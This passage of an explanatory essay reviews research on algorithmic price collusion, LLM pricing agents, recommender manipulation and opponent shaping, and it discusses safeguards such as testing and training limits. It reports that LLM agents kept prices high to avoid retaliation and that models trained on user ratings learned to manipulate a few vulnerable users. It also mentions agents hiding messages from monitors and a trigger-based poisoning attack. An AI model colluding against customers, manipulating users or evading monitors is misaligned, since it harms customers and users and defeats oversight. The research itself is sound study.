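Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated such a market. Each of two firms pays 1 to make a unit of its product. The products differ a little, so the more expensive firm keeps some customers. According to den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, both firms would charge about 1.47 if they competed for a single period, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93. The model's demand formula gives these profits per period, with the row firm's first:

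| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.93** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

At the high prices, the two firms together earn 0.23 more than at the low prices, and customers lose 0.39 by the usual measure of consumer benefit for this formula.

Each firm used a Q-learning program to set its price. The program chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level, based only on the two firms' prices in the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 Q-values to learn. The programs chose prices at random at first, and did so less often over time. They couldn't send messages and weren't designed to cooperate. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings and stopped each one when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

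They measured the result by the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% under monopoly. Across the settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the most closely examined case it was 85%, meaning each firm earned about 44% more than under competition.

High prices could mean only that the programs had failed to find better ones. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and both usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. For example, if both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. No program learned to punish forever, probably because random exploration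 would soon have trapped both in a permanent price war.

When the programs had no memory, or were set to maximize only immediate profit, prices stayed close to the competitive level. The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and to 56% with four.

These programs are naive learners, so the study is evidence about learned cooperation rather than opponent shaping. It shows that sellers can, without learning-aware software, reach an outcome that harms customers.

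### Training time and exploration

With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would be 97 years if prices changed every hour. They also explored far more than a business could afford. In the case examined closely, the exploration formula implies that they still chose two-thirds of their prices at random after 100,000 periods, or 11 years of hourly changes.

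Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that profits started to rise long before learning finished and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. However, cooperation learned with one partner transferred poorly to another. When they paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

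Den Boer and colleagues also dispute the claim that the programs collude. They show that strategies without a reward-and-punishment scheme can produce the same price pattern after a forced cut. In a simplified market with only two prices, much of the high pricing came from such strategies. A simple alternative also outperformed Q-learning, so a firm would have a reason to switch. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement".

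These are good reasons to doubt that firms would end up colluding with this particular algorithm, but they don't rule out collusion with others. Den Boer and colleagues themselves expect that researchers could build a practical algorithm that colludes. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer method that uses neural networks. It learns faster because each observation also updates its estimates for similar prices. It could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly. But the rival's punishment made a price cut unprofitable in only 36% of the tests. In the other tests, a firm could usually gain only a few hundredths of a percent by deviating.

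The best evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations. According to Frick's summary of a study by Assad and colleagues, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't change significantly when only one station did. The increase took a couple of years. This is what one would expect if the programs had gradually learned not to undercut each other, but firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so we can't tell from the data which mechanism was responsible.

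### Prices set by language models

Language models don't need the long training period. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market and told each to maximise its own long-run profit. Every period, each agent read its notes and up to 100 periods of market history, including its rival's prices, and set a price. Within 300 periods, which would take less than two weeks if prices changed hourly, prices were well above the competitive level.

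The wording of the instructions affected the prices the agents charged. They charged 1.69 on average when the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. With a version that instead repeated the importance of profit, they charged more and earned nearly the full monopoly profit. In February 2026 the researchers tried the second version with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79.

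To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. This shows that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid retaliation, though there may be other causes.

The objection that the firms must use matching software still has some force. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested it with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

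| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals or information weakened cooperation, while a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one tended to follow. The Q-learning result is weak evidence about the long run, because the test lasted 1,000 periods and Q-learners need hundreds of thousands of them.

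How a company connects the model to its market can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every sale. Most ordinary learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price, but language models that set a price every period from the full price history kept prices high. When the models instead worked from summaries of their own profits and chose price probabilities for the next 25 periods, they moved towards competition. In some mixed pairs, one agent held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both stayed above cost.

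Bichler and colleagues also observe that a language model may avoid a profitable price cut because it predicts that the cut would lower its rival's future prices. This is a simple form of the planning in the fourth condition, and the agents did it without training in opponent shaping.

Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, according to Fish and colleagues. Keppo and colleagues note that such systems are too recent to have produced public data at scale, so it is not yet known whether they raise prices outside simulations. Language models that shop for people may also be at risk. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit these models' biases.

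### People as the learners

People also adapt to the systems they use. A recommendation service interacts with the same person thousands of times, records what that person clicks and can adjust in response. If its designers train it to increase engagement over months, all four conditions hold.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), tested how far a program could steer people's choices. They trained a neural network to imitate how people learn in simple games, then trained a second program to influence that network. This resembles how M-FOS trains. The second program then played against real people. In one game it had to assign the same number of rewards to each of two options, but it could steer people towards one by placing rewards on the other when it expected them not to choose that option. In a game of trust, a program rewarded for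 its own earnings learned to build people's trust and then betray it, while one rewarded for fairness led them towards more equal outcomes.

A recommender that shapes its users might change what they want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out that a system trained for long-term engagement has an incentive to make its users easier to satisfy. In their simulations, a recommender could avoid such manipulation and still keep users engaged if its training penalised preference changes outside a range the designers considered safe.

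The analogy with opponent shaping fails when a recommender changes a person's preferences. A shaper changes its opponent's policy but not the opponent's rewards, so a researcher can check whether the opponent ended up better or worse off. A person whose preferences have changed may be better off judged by the new preferences and worse off judged by the old ones, and the payoffs don't determine which to use. People can also stop using a service or warn each other about it, which the victims in these games couldn't do.

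Language models trained on users' approval raise a similar problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly have revealed the manipulation. But the models were trained only to get a good rating in the current conversation, so this is not yet shaping, which means steering how someone learns over time.

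### A way to cooperate or a means of attack

Researchers on cooperative AI see shaping as a way to avoid the mutual defection that naive learners usually reach. M-FOS and ShapeLLM both led opponents to cooperate when the shaper's reward favoured it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adds that a shaper could bring about cooperation whatever its opponents' goals. This would be useful between companies or countries, where neither side can redesign the other's agent.

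Attackers also want to influence systems they don't control. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, so testing each one alone is not enough. They also warn that agents may hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking communication, where monitors may be unable to find them. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) identify collusion in an energy market as one risk. Both works try to anticipate problems, the second partly by using invented scenarios, so neither shows how common such failures are.

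The two groups largely agree about what shaping can do but differ on who is likely to use it and against whom. M-FOS exploited weaker learners when it sought only its own return, and companies will usually deploy agents to serve their own interests. Selfish shapers can still cooperate with each other, as the COALA-PG agents did, but those agents also extorted the naive learners in the same population. The argument for optimism is therefore most convincing when agents have similar abilities, and the argument for security concerns when they don't. Early deployment looks more like the second situation, with a few sophisticated agents among many simple ones.

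Pricing complicates the hopeful case even between equals, because cooperation between two agents can be exactly what a third party needs protection from.

### Safeguards

The most common proposal for reducing these risks is to train an agent with varied partners. This helped Weis and colleagues' agents learn to cooperate, but their three-step test showed that it can also create the flexibility that a shaper, an agent that steers another's learning, exploits. The training also has to include partners that try to exploit the agent, and it has to teach the agent to retaliate.

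Variety among deployed agents may also protect customers, though Keppo and colleagues' result for large and small models shows that it doesn't always help. They suggest that merger reviews should consider whether a deal would make firms' pricing objectives more alike. They also see their result on unequal data access as support for the theory behind the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted the sharing of information between competitors.

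A trained exploiter can reveal weaknesses that a fixed set of opponents would miss, as it did in Piche and colleagues' test. To check for shaping, the tester would have to leave the target's memory or retraining switched on, let the exploiter learn over many of the target's updates, and then compare the target's reward with the reward it could have guaranteed itself. That comparison would have exposed the problem immediately in ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma. The test is feasible for an agent that learns through notes, but much less so for a large model that takes weeks to retrain, because the exploiter may need to see the target learn many times. M-FOS needed thousands of simulated courses of learning for a game with two moves.

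Regulators could run similar tests on pricing software. Calvano and colleagues point out that a regulator can demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which it could not do with a human manager. Bichler and colleagues' findings imply that the regulator would need the whole system, including what the model sees and how often it acts, because the same model can price competitively in one set-up and keep prices high in another. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so firms are unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming the software.

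Instructions might be an easier remedy, but their effects are unpredictable. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. But Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken the threat of a future price war. The average price still stayed at 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

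Limits on learning from untrusted partners directly target the first condition. A company can exclude conversations with outside agents from training, cap the share of data that comes from any one of them, or erase an agent's notes between dealings. Fish and colleagues kept their agents' queries out of the models' training data, and they leave open whether training could otherwise become an indirect channel between agents. A percentage cap may not stop a deliberate attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes respond to a hidden trigger, even though the larger models had trained on far more text. That attack planted a trigger phrase and didn't change the model's incentives, so it is only indirect evidence about shaping.

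Stopping an agent from learning doesn't make it safe either. When an opponent stopped learning partway through a trial, Khan and colleagues' Shaper agent switched to exploiting the opponent's fixed policy. An agent without memory also can't recognise a partner that cheated it earlier. A fixed policy is safe only if it already retaliates, as tit-for-tat does.

In a market, however, the same policy could help keep prices high. A test that measured only the two agents' rewards would count that as a success, so a test of pricing agents also has to measure what customers pay.
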